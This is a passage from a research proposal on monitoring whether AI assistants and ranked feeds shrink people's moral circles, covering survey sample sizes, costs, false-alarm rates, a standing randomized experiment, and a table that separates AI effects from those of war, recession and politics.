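Kirkland and colleagues surveyed people in 36 countries before ChatGPT was released, so their data provide a baseline that nobody could collect now. Researchers could repeat the survey at the same universities with the same questions. With 6,665 people in each round, they could detect an overall shift of about 0.05 standard deviations. A typical country contributed only about 185 people, so a shift within that country would have to be at least 0.29 standard deviations to be detected.

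A reasonable minimum for one country would be a monthly survey of 1,500 randomly chosen people. They would complete the ten-entity scale, divide $5 between themselves, a local charity and a charity for refugees, and say which assistants and feeds they use. They would also answer questions about income, past votes and trust in other people, since low trust goes with smaller moral circles, whatever the cause. The $5 payments would cost $90,000 a year, much less than the interviews. About 6,000 of the respondents would share their usage records and answer again each year. Auditors would also ask the main assistants a fixed set of questions every week and save the answers.

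The last element is a standing experiment. Each year, 3,000 volunteers would agree to use whichever of two assistants the researchers assigned them, or to have their feeds ranked or unranked, for at least six months. That sample is large enough to detect a difference of about 0.10 SD between two equal groups. Only the companies have enough users to detect smaller effects.

The organisers should publish in advance their rules for raising an alarm. If they tested for a fall every month at 5% significance, they would have about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing had changed. A significant fall in a single month should therefore only prompt a closer look. A fall of 0.03 SD or more from one year to the next, along with a fall in the money people give to refugees, would be much better evidence of contraction.

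The table shows what the organisers should expect to find under each explanation.

| | AI | War | Recession | Party politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the fall begins | After audits find a change in an assistant or feed | After an attack or the outbreak of fighting | After jobs or incomes fall | After party leaders change their message |
| Whose concern falls most | Users of that system, compared with similar non-users | Most people, whatever they use | People and places that lose income | One party's supporters, whatever they use |
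| Who loses concern | Groups the system disparages or leaves out | The enemy and people associated with it | Often groups people already blamed | Groups the leaders attack |
| In the standing experiment | A gap opens between the groups | Both groups fall equally | Both groups fall equally | Both groups fall equally |

The experiment is the strongest evidence in the table, because the other rows can mislead. For example, a party's supporters may all favour the same assistant, or a company may change its model in the week a war begins. Politics or the war could then explain a difference in concern that seems to come from the AI.

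A real narrowing of concern will often have more than one cause. Suppose a war starts and concern for the enemy's civilians falls by 0.30 SD among volunteers using one assistant and by 0.20 SD among those using another. Most of the fall would have nothing to do with the choice of assistant, but the first assistant would have added about 0.10 SD compared with the second. If both assistants repeated the same government claims, the experiment would show no gap between the groups, and only the audits would reveal that the assistants had repeated those claims.

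The design would also work poorly if politicians, teachers and journalists relied on the same few assistants. People who never used an assistant would still hear its arguments from them, so the views of users and non-users would shift together, and the change would look like one caused by party politics. Comparing countries where different assistants dominate would help, though countries differ in many other ways.
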